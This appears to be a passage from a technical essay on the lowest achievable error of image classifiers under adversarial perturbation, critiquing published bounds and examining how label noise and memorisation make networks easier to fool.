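With more than two classes, knowing which pairs of balls overlap is not enough to determine the lowest possible error. Suppose three equally likely inputs belong to three different classes, and every two of their balls overlap, but no point lies in all three. A classifier that gives each point one fixed label can be right under attack on at most one of the three inputs, so its robust risk is at least two thirds. A classifier that tosses a coin between the two classes wherever two balls overlap, after the attacker has moved, is right half the time on every input, so its robust risk is one half.

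If one point lies in all three balls, the attacker can move every input there. The probabilities that the classifier gives each of the three answers at that point add up to at most 1, so even a randomised classifier fails at least two thirds of the time.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, expressed this as a linear program. Let $p_v$ be the probability of input $v$, and $q_v$ the probability that a randomised classifier is right on it under attack. The highest possible robust accuracy is

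$$\max_{q \ge 0} \sum_v p_v q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in e} q_v \le 1$$

for every group $e$ of inputs from different classes whose balls share a point. (In the discussion of three inputs, the paper prints this accuracy as if it were the loss.) Subtracting the result from 1 gives the lowest risk with randomisation allowed, which can be below the robust Bayes error of classifiers with fixed outputs. Two classes offer no such advantage.

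The CIFAR-10 training set, with 5,000 pictures in each of ten classes, has about $10^{37}$ candidate groups, so Dai and colleagues limit the size of the groups. This leaves out some constraints, which can only raise the computed accuracy, so the result is a valid lower limit on the error. They also compute an upper limit, which is close to the lower one for the radii that people use in practice. Solving each pair of classes separately and combining the answers gives a much looser limit. The gap between adversarially trained networks and the optimum was far larger with many classes than with two.

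### How far apart the pictures lie

If no two balls of opposite classes meet, no points can be paired and the robust Bayes error of the sample is zero. Two balls of radius $r$ can meet only if their centres are at most $2r$ apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked this for four image datasets by finding, for each image, the closest one with a different label.

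| Data | Usual $\ell_\infty$ radius | Distance at which balls meet | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test to a training picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training pictures, including a duplicate with two different labels. Such duplicates make some error unavoidable, but three pictures raise the error by at most 0.004 percentage points. Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet classes, needed a similar small clean-up.

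Zhao and colleagues (2021), whose reliability method depends on this separation, describe $r$ as three to seven times the usual radius. But the measured ratio is for the distance between classes, which is $2r$, so for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, $r$ is only about half as large as they describe.

Yang and colleagues also proved that a separated distribution has a perfect robust classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closest member. No change smaller than $r$ can fool it because, as in the earlier argument, the balls around inputs from different classes do not overlap. If real photographs are separated in this way, the robust Bayes error is zero at that radius, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the usual loss of accuracy comes from the training methods.

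Their experiments offer some support for this. Robustly trained networks did much better on training images than on test images, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed the gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and it emphasises the amount of training data.

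But the measurements cover only a sample from the distribution that the theorem is about. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that close pictures of different classes must be rare, because none turned up in the test sets. That argument is weaker than it looks, because hardly any two pictures are close in thousands of dimensions, whatever their labels.

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 inputs, each made of 3,072 numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides each label. The closest two inputs would almost certainly be more than 0.9 apart. By the measure in the table, these data would be far better separated than CIFAR-10, yet no classifier could predict the labels of new inputs better than chance, so the Bayes error would be 50 per cent.

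In general, the robust Bayes error of a sample is too low on average, because the best classifier for a sample can fit chance patterns in it. Suppose we draw a single input from each of the two bell curves. The two balls of radius 0.5 meet with probability 22 per cent, and when they do, an attack can make any classifier get one of the two inputs wrong. The average error is therefore 11 per cent, compared with a true value of 30.9 per cent. More data corrects this, but in high dimensions it takes far more than anyone has.

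### The bound of 67.49 per cent

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They calculate that no classifier can exceed 67.49 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, and note that the best published result rose only from 53.89 per cent in 2017 to 62.84 per cent in 2023. Their perturbation radius is 2/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, a quarter of the usual one.

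Zhang and Sun argue that robust training assigns each example's label to every point in the ball around it, so labels mix where balls of different classes overlap. Over the whole distribution, this amounts to a convolution, which replaces each input with a random point in its ball. They prove that this convolution never lowers the Bayes error. On Moons, an artificial problem with two crescent-shaped classes, convolution with radius 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54 to 9.24 per cent. On Chan, another artificial problem, it rose from 5.39 to 9.66 per cent.

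The blurred Bayes error is a valid lower limit on the robust Bayes error, because a classifier that is right throughout a ball is also right at a random point in it. But random noise is much weaker than an attack. For the two bell curves at radius 0.5, blurring raises the Bayes error only from 15.9 to 16.8 per cent, while the attack raises it to 30.9. Certified robustness requires being right at every point in the ball, whereas optimising for the blurred distribution only rewards being right at most points on average. The paper's first theorem wrongly equates the two objectives, because its proof drops the requirement to be right at every point when it turns the expression into a convolution.

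Zhang and Sun get the figure of 67.49 per cent from a further calculation, in which they blur the distribution and assign each point its most probable class after blurring. If the ball around an input contains points assigned to different classes, they count that input as an error with probability 1. For other inputs, they count the probability that the label differs from the most probable class. As in the robust risk from the earlier sections, robustness here requires every point in the ball to receive the label of the centre.

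They also consider a stricter requirement, under which the classifier must match the true label of every point in the ball. If any of those points can occur with two different labels, no classifier can be robust at the centre. With the bell curves, every input could belong to either class, so every classifier fails this requirement on every input.

The experiments showed a similar effect. Under the stricter requirement, certified accuracy on Moons fell from 84.24 per cent to less than 0.00001 per cent as test samples grew large enough to contain a contradictory neighbour for nearly every input. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 60.12 to 54.26 per cent. Zhang and Sun see such drops as a reason to rethink the requirement.

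### Two errors and a missing bandwidth

The calculation behind the bound is unsound even when the distribution is known exactly. For the two bell curves, it gives a minimum error of 31.6 per cent, which would limit accuracy to 68.4 per cent, but the sign rule reaches 69.1 per cent. The figures differ because the formula measures the error on inputs that the blurring has already moved.

A second flaw can matter much more. The formula counts errors near the boundaries of one particular classifier, but another classifier may do better by having no boundary there. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, those between 4.6 and 5.4 are in class 1, all others are in class 0, and the radius is 0.5. After blurring, class 1 is still the more probable class between 4.6 and 5.4. Every input from 4.1 to 5.9 therefore has two classes in its ball, and the formula gives a maximum accuracy of 82 per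 cent. But a classifier that always predicts class 0 has a robust accuracy of 92 per cent.

The distribution of CIFAR-10 images is unknown, so Zhang and Sun estimate it with kernel density estimation, which puts a small hill of probability on every training image of a class and adds up the hills. The width of the hills, called the bandwidth, determines how much the classes overlap in the estimate, but Zhang and Sun do not report it.

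The estimated robust Bayes error can depend heavily on the width of the Gaussians used to estimate the class distributions. Suppose one class contains only the input 0 and the other only the input 1, so that an attack of radius 0.1 never succeeds against a threshold at 0.5. Placing a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each input makes the estimated classes overlap and gives a robust Bayes error of 21.2 per cent. For the same data, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 0.003 per cent.

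More pictures would eventually make the choice of bandwidth less important, but a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 hardly has this effect. Under the standard guarantee for smooth densities, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$. With $d = 3{,}072$, increasing the number of pictures from one to 5,000 reduces this error by about 1 per cent.

Yang and colleagues get an unavoidable error of zero because they treat the sample as if it were the distribution, and isolated points never overlap. Zhang and Sun, who get 32.5 per cent from the same photographs, spread each point over a region of unknown size, which can create overlap that the distribution does not have.

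Zhang and Sun respond to the separation results by arguing that taking or compressing a picture loses information, so some Bayes error must exist. They cite the disagreement among annotators in CIFAR-10H, but the comparison with the original labels showed that much of it came from the annotators rather than the pictures. Even if the Bayes error is a few per cent, the robust Bayes error would not reach 32.5 per cent without further overlap between the classes, and the evidence for that overlap is the density estimate.

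### Networks that exceed the bound

In Zhang and Sun's experiments, no trained network exceeded its bound. This is only weak support for the bounds, because although a network above its bound would refute it, a poor network can stay below a bound that is wrong.

The CIFAR-10 record in the previous section is 75.28 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 8/255. A classifier that withstands all changes of up to 8/255 also withstands all changes of up to 2/255, so the record is nearly 8 points above the supposed maximum. The bound could be correct only if AutoAttack had missed adversarial examples within 2/255, a quarter of the radius it searched, for about one picture in thirteen.

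Certificates avoid this doubt. The most useful ones for the comparison come from randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy with an ordinary network, and returns the most frequent class. If that class has probability $p > 1/2$ under noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, no change with an $\ell_2$ norm below

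$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.98$ the certified radius is 0.51.

These certificates use a different norm from Zhang and Sun's, but a bound in one norm implies a bound in the other. If each of an image's 3,072 numbers changes by at most 2/255, the $\ell_2$ norm of the change is at most $\sqrt{3072} \times 2/255$, or about 0.43. A certificate for an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 therefore covers the whole ball that Zhang and Sun consider. Huanran Chen and co-authors report a certified accuracy above 70 per cent on CIFAR-10 at that radius in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024). This exceeds 67.49 per cent, even though the attacker can choose from a larger set of changes.

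Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so the method estimates it from a finite number of noisy copies, which leaves a small chance, usually 0.1 per cent per picture, that a certificate is wrong. That chance is far too small to explain a difference of more than two points, so the bound of 67.49 per cent is almost certainly too low.

The same networks give an upper bound on the robust Bayes error, because no classifier can have a robust risk below it. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, that bound is about 24.7 per cent if AutoAttack found an adversarial example for every image that has one. The pairings and distances from finite samples do not establish any useful lower bound above the ordinary Bayes error.

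### Tolerating a few bad points

A weaker requirement leads to a much lower unavoidable error. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, study classifiers that must be right at the input and keep the same answer on all but a share $\kappa$ of random points in its ball. (A randomised-smoothing certificate is different. It covers every point in the ball, and only our confidence in it is less than complete.)

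On the bell curves with radius 0.5 and $\kappa = 0.1$, the sign rule passes at a correctly classified input if the input is at least 0.4 from the boundary, because then at most a tenth of its ball lies on the wrong side. Its error falls from 30.9 to 27.4 per cent. Zhang and Sun prove that, for the best classifier, an input that passes this test at $\ell_\infty$ radius $r$ in $n$ dimensions is also fully robust within a smaller radius,

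$$r\,\big(1 - (2\kappa)^{1/n}\big).$$

In one dimension this gives the 0.4 of the example. In 3,072 dimensions it gives about 1/1,900 of the original radius, so the requirement guarantees almost no protection against a deliberate attack and lowers accuracy correspondingly little. For the high-dimensional image data, the calculated maximum accuracy was more than 27 per cent higher than under full robustness, and it rises further as $\kappa$ grows.

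They also prove that the best classifier under this requirement always agrees with the majority of its own answers in the ball. One can impose this property on a trained network by taking the majority of its answers at random nearby points. With 100 points per picture, a CIFAR-10 network trained on randomly altered pictures improved from 76.07 to 81.38 per cent by this measure. The best network, which was trained specifically for the measure, improved only from 90.63 to 90.77 per cent.

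That network came within 0.2 points of the calculated maximum, which puts the maximum near 91 per cent. This also looks too low, because ordinary networks classify about 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, and random changes of at most 2/255 seldom change their predictions. The calculation uses the same formula and density estimates as the bound for full robustness.

The weaker requirement may be the right one for a car's camera that is subject to random sensor noise but not to attacks.

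### Pictures whose meaning changes inside the ball

Robust risk is calculated on the assumption that every point in the ball has the same correct label as the centre. Florian Tramèr and co-authors tested this assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They altered images within the radius for which a network was robust, in some cases provably, until people saw a different class. The network kept its original answer, as it had been trained to do, so it was wrong by human judgement. Making the network more robust in the usual sense made this mistake more frequent.

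This alone does not prove that the robust Bayes error is positive, because robust risk still counts the original label as correct. The error is positive if real pictures of the second class occur close enough to the altered picture. For example, if a slightly changed 3 looks like an 8, people probably also write 8s that look like it, and the ball around such an 8 overlaps the ball around the original 3. A data set of 60,000 digits may not contain such an 8, so the measured distances may not reveal the overlap.

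The most direct evidence for photographs at the usual radius comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Brian Bartoldson and co-authors trained CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes with different amounts of computation and data, and fitted a formula that predicts robust accuracy from all three. Their best network reached 74 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. The formula predicts that accuracy will improve slowly and then plateau near 90 per cent.

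They also showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled this network. They estimate from the answers that human accuracy under such attacks would also level off near 90 per cent. They attribute this limit to attacks that produce invalid pictures, which no longer fit their original labels.

The two figures are strikingly close, but neither is a proven limit. The plateau is extrapolated from one family of training methods, so it may include approximation and estimation error that a different method would remove. The human figure comes from a small study, and a classifier could be more accurate than people. Networks already recover the original labels of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures more reliably than annotators do, and they might also do so on attacked pictures. The human figure could also be too high, since the attack searched for changes that fool a network, not people. A robust Bayes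 error of around 10 per cent at radius 8/255 is plausible and fits the upper limit of 24.7 per cent, but a much smaller error would also fit that limit.

### Smaller and differently shaped balls

Each of these figures holds only for one radius and one way of measuring distance. On the bell curves, reducing the radius from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the robust Bayes error from 30.9 to 22.7 per cent, and at radius zero it returns to 15.9 per cent. On CIFAR-10, invalid pictures like those Bartoldson and co-authors found should be rarer at a radius of 4/255 or 2/255, because a more limited attacker is less likely to change what a picture shows.

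If one set of permitted changes lies inside another, its robust Bayes error is lower or the same. Often, though, neither of two common sets contains the other. For example, an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5 contains changes of 0.5 to a single colour value, which an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 forbids, while the $\ell_\infty$ ball contains changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 1.74. The robust Bayes error for one of these sets therefore gives no limit for the other.

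Another definition of the attack allows only changes that preserve the true class. Under this definition, the robust Bayes error is zero at every radius if every possible picture has one certain label. Nobody can enforce the definition exactly, because that requires knowing the correct label of every picture in the ball, including those people disagree about.

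## How wrong labels in the training data make networks easier to fool

Wrong labels can raise both Bayes error and estimation error, which are separate terms in the sum. The flip formula showed that they raise the Bayes error of the recorded labels. A network memorises a label when it fits the label without being able to predict it from the other examples. If a network memorises wrong labels, its robust estimation error rises too, often by much more than the Bayes error.

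### A small wrong region around each mislabelled point

A large network can fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, and still do well on new inputs, which theorists call benign overfitting. It can do this by giving the wrong answer only in a tiny region around each mislabelled example. New inputs almost never fall inside these regions, so they barely raise the ordinary test error. But an attacker can fool the network on any input that an allowed perturbation can move into one.

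Suppose inputs are spread evenly around a circle of circumference 1 and all belong to class 0, but some recorded labels are flipped to 1. A network fits 10,000 training examples by outputting 1 only in a region one millionth wide around each mislabelled one. An attacker who can move an input by up to 0.001 in either direction can then fool the network anywhere in a stretch about 0.002 long around each mislabelled example. Allowing for overlaps, $k$ mislabelled examples make an average share $1-(1-0.002)^k$ of the circle vulnerable.

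| Labels flipped | Mislabelled examples | Ordinary risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.01% | 18% |
| 5% | 500 | 0.05% | 63% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 86% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 0.2% | 98% |

Both risks measure error against the intended labels. A rule that always outputs 0 has zero risk of either kind, so if the architecture can represent that rule, everything in the last two columns is estimation error.

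### Two theorems about networks that fit every label

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a general version of this argument. Suppose $Z$ balls of radius $\rho$ together contain at least a share $c_1$ of all inputs, each ball contains at least a share $c_2/Z$, and the intended label is constant within each ball. Each training label flips with probability $\eta$. If the number of training examples satisfies

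$$m \ge \frac{Z}{\eta c_2}\,\ln\frac{Z}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all the recorded labels has a robust risk of at least $c_1$ at radius $2\rho$.

The proof uses the probability that a random training example lands in a given ball and has a flipped label, which is at least $\eta c_2/Z$. The chance that none of the $m$ examples does both is at most $e^{-\eta c_2 m/Z}$, which the condition on $m$ keeps below $\delta/Z$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every ball contains a mislabelled example. Two points in the same ball are at most $2\rho$ apart, so the attacker can reach that example from anywhere in the ball.

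Five hundred arcs of length 0.002 cover the circle. With 5 per cent label noise and $\delta = 0.01$, about 108,000 examples are enough to make every input vulnerable at radius 0.002. This holds for any architecture and training method, as long as the classifier fits every training label.

It is unclear whether photographs fall into such balls. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumptions that each ball has a minimum share of the inputs and only one class. Take any closed and bounded region $C$ that contains a share $\mu(C)$ of the inputs, and let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $r/2$ needed to cover it. If

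$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every classifier that fits the recorded labels has a robust risk of at least $\mu(C)/4$ at radius $r$. On the circle this takes about 921,000 examples and guarantees a robust risk of only 25 per cent. The theorem is weaker than the earlier one in this easy case, but it applies to distributions that the earlier one does not cover.

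Its main limitation is the covering number $N$, which can grow exponentially with dimension. Covering every possible MNIST picture for an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.2 takes $5^{784}$ balls, or about $10^{548}$ (Paleka and Sanyal's rougher estimate is $10^{784}$). Experiments show the effect of label noise with 50,000 pictures.

No proof can close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal constructed a task on a sphere in $d$ dimensions where some classifier fits $1.01^d$ noisy examples, yet has robust risk that goes to zero as $d$ grows. For $d = 3{,}072$, that is about 19 trillion examples. The mislabelled points are so far apart that the balls around them contain almost none of the other inputs.

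### Experiments with flipped labels

Label noise harms real networks well before the theorems' conditions are met. Sanyal and colleagues took one picture of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST, made 4,000 training pictures by adding random noise to them, and flipped some of the labels. They then trained a four-layer network and attacked it at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 64/255. When the training pictures differed very little, the network could not fit the wrong labels, and its ordinary and robust errors both stayed low. With more variation, it could tell individual pictures apart and memorise their labels. Sanyal (2021), in *Identifying and Exploiting Structures for Reliable Deep Learning*, describes an intermediate case in which ordinary test error stays very low while robust error rises rapidly as memorisation begins.

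Most of the attacked pictures also lay close to mislabelled training pictures of the opposite class in the network's last hidden layer, as the mechanism predicts. After 20 training steps, the network had learned the correct labels but not the wrong ones, and far fewer attacks succeeded than after 160 steps, when it had fitted the wrong labels too.

On the full MNIST set, and on CIFAR-10 with three standard architectures, robust error also rose much faster with label noise than ordinary error did. Paleka and Sanyal read approximate values from one of the CIFAR-10 graphs. With 10 per cent of the labels randomised, an $\ell_\infty$ change of about 0.004, an eighth of the usual radius of 8/255, produced a robust error of 80 per cent. With 70 per cent randomised, a change of about 0.001 was enough.

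Sanyal concludes that a network that fits all its training labels can be robust only if label noise is removed, and that removing it is not enough. Ordinary networks are indeed easy to fool even when trained on clean labels. But removing label noise is not always necessary, since on the sphere a classifier can fit many wrong labels and remain robust.

### Why the wrong regions reach so far

Networks seem to have larger misclassified regions than those on the circle, especially where ordinary inputs never occur. If the regions were as small as on the circle, label noise would hardly matter in thousands of dimensions.

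Paleka and Sanyal illustrate this with inputs that lie on a line in a plane. The misclassified region around a mislabelled example is shaped like a T. Its stem touches the line only at the example, and its head runs parallel to the line, just above it. No ordinary input lies in the head, so the head adds nothing to the ordinary risk, but an attacker can move any input beneath it into the head. If each head extends 0.01 to either side, 100 mislabelled examples on a line of length 1 expose at least 87 per cent of the inputs to attack (ignoring the ends of the line). Without the heads, an attacker who can move inputs by at most 0.001 could exploit only 18 per cent of them.

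Smoothness can make a classifier easier to fool, because one that changes its answer gradually around a wrong label has a larger wrong region than one that changes it abruptly. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that ordinary networks with one hidden layer become vulnerable after a number of noisy examples that grows only polynomially with dimension. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows theoretically that fitting noise can make the adversarial risk extremely large even when the true function is itself robust.

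### Random mistakes and human mistakes

Paleka and Sanyal proved that flipping labels at random produces at least half the robust risk that an attacker could produce by choosing which labels to flip. The result holds if the random case has twice the attack radius and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor.

Human labelling mistakes tend to be less harmful than random ones, because people more often mislabel unusual pictures. Suppose half of all inputs belong to 10 common types and half to 10,000 rare types, and an attacker can change an input into any other of the same type but not into one of a different type. Randomly mislabelling 10 per cent of a training set of 100 examples puts about five wrong labels among the common types, which exposes about 20 per cent of all inputs to attack. If the 10 wrong labels all fall on rare types instead, they expose at most 0.05 per cent.

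Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on labels chosen by majority vote among three annotators per picture. About 9 per cent of these labels were wrong on CIFAR-10 and about 40 per cent on CIFAR-100. Networks that had fitted these labels were more robust than networks that had fitted the same proportion of random errors, and on CIFAR-10 they were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels. Experiments with random errors therefore overstate how much of an ordinary network's vulnerability comes from annotators' mistakes.

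### Noise that adversarial training creates

Adversarial training gives an altered picture the label of the original. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue that this creates label noise even if every original label is correct, because altering a picture can make it more ambiguous or move it towards another class.

For the two bell curves with means $-1$ and $+1$, 73 per cent of ordinary inputs at 0.5 belong to the upper class. If an attacker moves every input half a unit towards the other class, only 62 per cent of the inputs that end up at 0.5 belong to it. The training labels at that point are then more mixed, so a network that fits them all has to memorise more. Under the robust risk, the original labels are still correct, and the extra disagreement at 0.5 is part of the robust Bayes error.

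Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the share $p_e$ of altered training examples whose assigned label differs from the true one. For an idealised attack at radius $r$ on $n$ examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$p_e \ge \frac{r}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{r^2}{4}\sigma_M - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $q$ is the average true probability of the recorded label before the attack, $L$ limits how fast that probability can change, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are its smallest and largest curvature. The factor $1-q$ directly connects the two kinds of error, because the bound rises as the original pictures become more ambiguous. If every picture has one certain label, $q$ is 1 and the bound is useless. The proof also assumes that the probability curves upwards in every direction throughout the ball, which is a strong assumption for photographs.

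Dong and colleagues altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures once, at a radius of 16/255, and then trained a network on them in the ordinary way. Its test error fell and then rose, as in robust overfitting. A network trained on the unaltered pictures showed no such rise, and random noise did not cause overfitting even at a radius of 80/255. In adversarial training, the overfitting disappeared when the radius was small or when they kept only pictures whose labels other networks predicted confidently. These results are what one would expect if ambiguous altered pictures cause robust overfitting.

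### Hard examples with correct labels

A correct label can have the same effect as noise. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) separates training examples into a learnable set, which a network can learn robustly, and an unlearnable set, which it can't. When the labels of the unlearnable set were shuffled, the network still reached nearly 100 per cent robust accuracy on that set during training, and its robust accuracy on test pictures followed the same curve as with the correct labels. Shuffling labels in the learnable set had a very different effect.

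The correct labels of the unlearnable examples therefore did not help the network, and correcting any wrong labels among them would not have helped either. This agrees with Dong and colleagues if the unlearnable examples are the ones whose labels no longer fit after the attack, but the experiment does not show that they are.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* why attacks affect hard examples most. With the logistic loss, the size of a weight update depends on one minus the predicted probability of the label. Suppose an attack lowers every score by 0.5. This quantity rises from 0.018 to 0.029 for an easy example with a score of 4, but from 0.27 to 0.38 for a hard one with a score of 1. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, robust test accuracy began to fall when the network began to fit the 10,000 hardest training pictures, while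 its training accuracy on the easiest 10,000 did not change.

Adversarial training resists memorisation to some extent. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15 per cent of MNIST's 60,000 training pictures, which is 9,000 pictures, of which about 8,100 would have a wrong label. An ordinarily trained network fitted all the random labels, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training pictures, of which 994 had random labels. The adversarially trained network therefore still fitted most of the wrong labels, although they take this result as evidence that robust training ignores label noise.

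Training that keeps a network from fitting mislabelled pictures can also keep it from fitting rare but correctly labelled ones, because the network cannot easily tell them apart. Sanyal and colleagues found test pictures that adversarially trained networks got wrong, along with nearly identical training pictures that those networks had failed to fit. Ordinarily trained networks got both right. Not memorising such examples lowers the robust risk but raises the ordinary estimation error, which may account for part of the accuracy that adversarial training loses on ordinary pictures.

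### Softer labels

If memorising certain labels makes networks easier to fool, one remedy is to make those labels less definite. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) trained eight kinds of network on the share of annotators who chose each label in CIFAR-10H. Each network learned from 9,000 pictures and was tested on the 50,000 in the original training set. Average accuracy was 84.5 per cent, compared with 83.5 per cent for the same networks trained on single labels. On pictures of related but different things, such as zebras in place of horses, it rose from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent.

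Peterson and colleagues also report that the networks became significantly more resistant to attack. Such results can overstate robustness, because softer labels can flatten the loss that an attack follows, and the attack may then fail to find adversarial examples that still exist.

Soft labels cost less to get from a trained network than from people. In distillation, a second network learns partly from the first one's predicted probabilities. Dong and colleagues applied this to adversarial training, with an adversarially trained network as the teacher. Suppose the recorded label is "cat", and the teacher gives an altered picture a 70 per cent probability of being a cat and 30 per cent of being a dog. If the teacher has a weight of 0.8, the new label is 76 per cent cat and 24 per cent dog. They chose this weight, and a second setting that adjusts the teacher's confidence, based on how well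 the resulting probabilities predicted labels on separate validation pictures. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at radius 8/255.

| Data | Training labels | Robust accuracy, best point in training | Robust accuracy, end of training | Ordinary accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 47.35% | 41.42% | 84.91% |
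| CIFAR-10 | Distilled, standard settings | 48.76% | 46.33% | 85.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distilled, fitted settings | 49.05% | 48.80% | 84.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 24.79% | 19.75% | 57.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | Distilled, standard settings | 25.77% | 23.58% | 60.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | Distilled, fitted settings | 26.36% | 26.24% | 59.05% |

On CIFAR-10, the fitted soft labels raised robust accuracy by 7.4 points at the end of training. Most of this gain comes from avoiding robust overfitting, which early stopping also does. Compared with plain adversarial training at its best checkpoint, the soft labels raised robust accuracy by 1.7 points and ordinary accuracy by 1.6 points, so better labels can improve both at once.

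Memorisation may not fully explain these gains. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) observes that researchers still lack a unified explanation for why softened labels both raise peak robust accuracy and reduce robust overfitting.

### Removing examples and refining classes

Another option is to remove the troublesome examples. Lee and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes over the data, then continued training either without the hardest images or with all of them. Removing the hardest images raised ordinary accuracy after ordinary training and robust accuracy after adversarial training, and the gain in robust accuracy was larger.

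It is hard to decide how many hard examples to remove, since they include rare pictures with useful information. Ambiguous pictures are a minority in CIFAR-10. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), Zhang and Evans measured a label uncertainty below 0.1 for more than 80 per cent of its test pictures. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer to keep every example and smooth its label in proportion to its difficulty. Label smoothing moves a little probability from the recorded class to the others. An easy picture of a frog might keep almost all its probability on "frog", while one that the network has often misclassified might keep only 80 per cent. They report that this improves robustness across several datasets and training methods.

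Training on more detailed labels can also make networks harder to fool. The 100 classes in CIFAR-100 are sorted into broader groups. Sanyal and colleagues trained one network on the 100 classes and summed its scores within each group, and trained another directly on the groups. Neither had adversarial training, but the first was harder to fool at every perturbation radius they tested.

### Whether these gains are still reductions of estimation error

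Soft labels, smoothing, distillation and pruning change only what the network learns from, so both Bayes errors stay the same. With a fixed architecture, these methods therefore improve robust risk only by reducing robust estimation error. Training on detailed classes is a slight exception because it adds outputs and a summing step to the network, which could also change the approximation error.

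Relabelling changes the Bayes error only if the new labels also define the right answer on new inputs, as with the majority votes of several annotators. Deleting ambiguous pictures from a test set lowers the measured Bayes error without improving any network.

Every result here is therefore compatible with the original claim, because by the definitions the robustness gains are still reductions of estimation error. This does not mean that label noise matters only for the Bayes error, or that someone who wants a robust network can ignore it.

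Suppose the labels of new inputs on the circle also flip 5 per cent of the time. No classifier can then have a robust risk below 5 per cent, which is the robust Bayes error. The network that memorised its training labels has a robust risk of 65.1 per cent, so its robust estimation error is 60.1 points. If more careful annotators reduce the flips to 1 per cent in both the training data and the new inputs, the robust Bayes error falls by 4 points. The retrained network has only 100 wrong labels to memorise, and its robust estimation error falls by 42 points.
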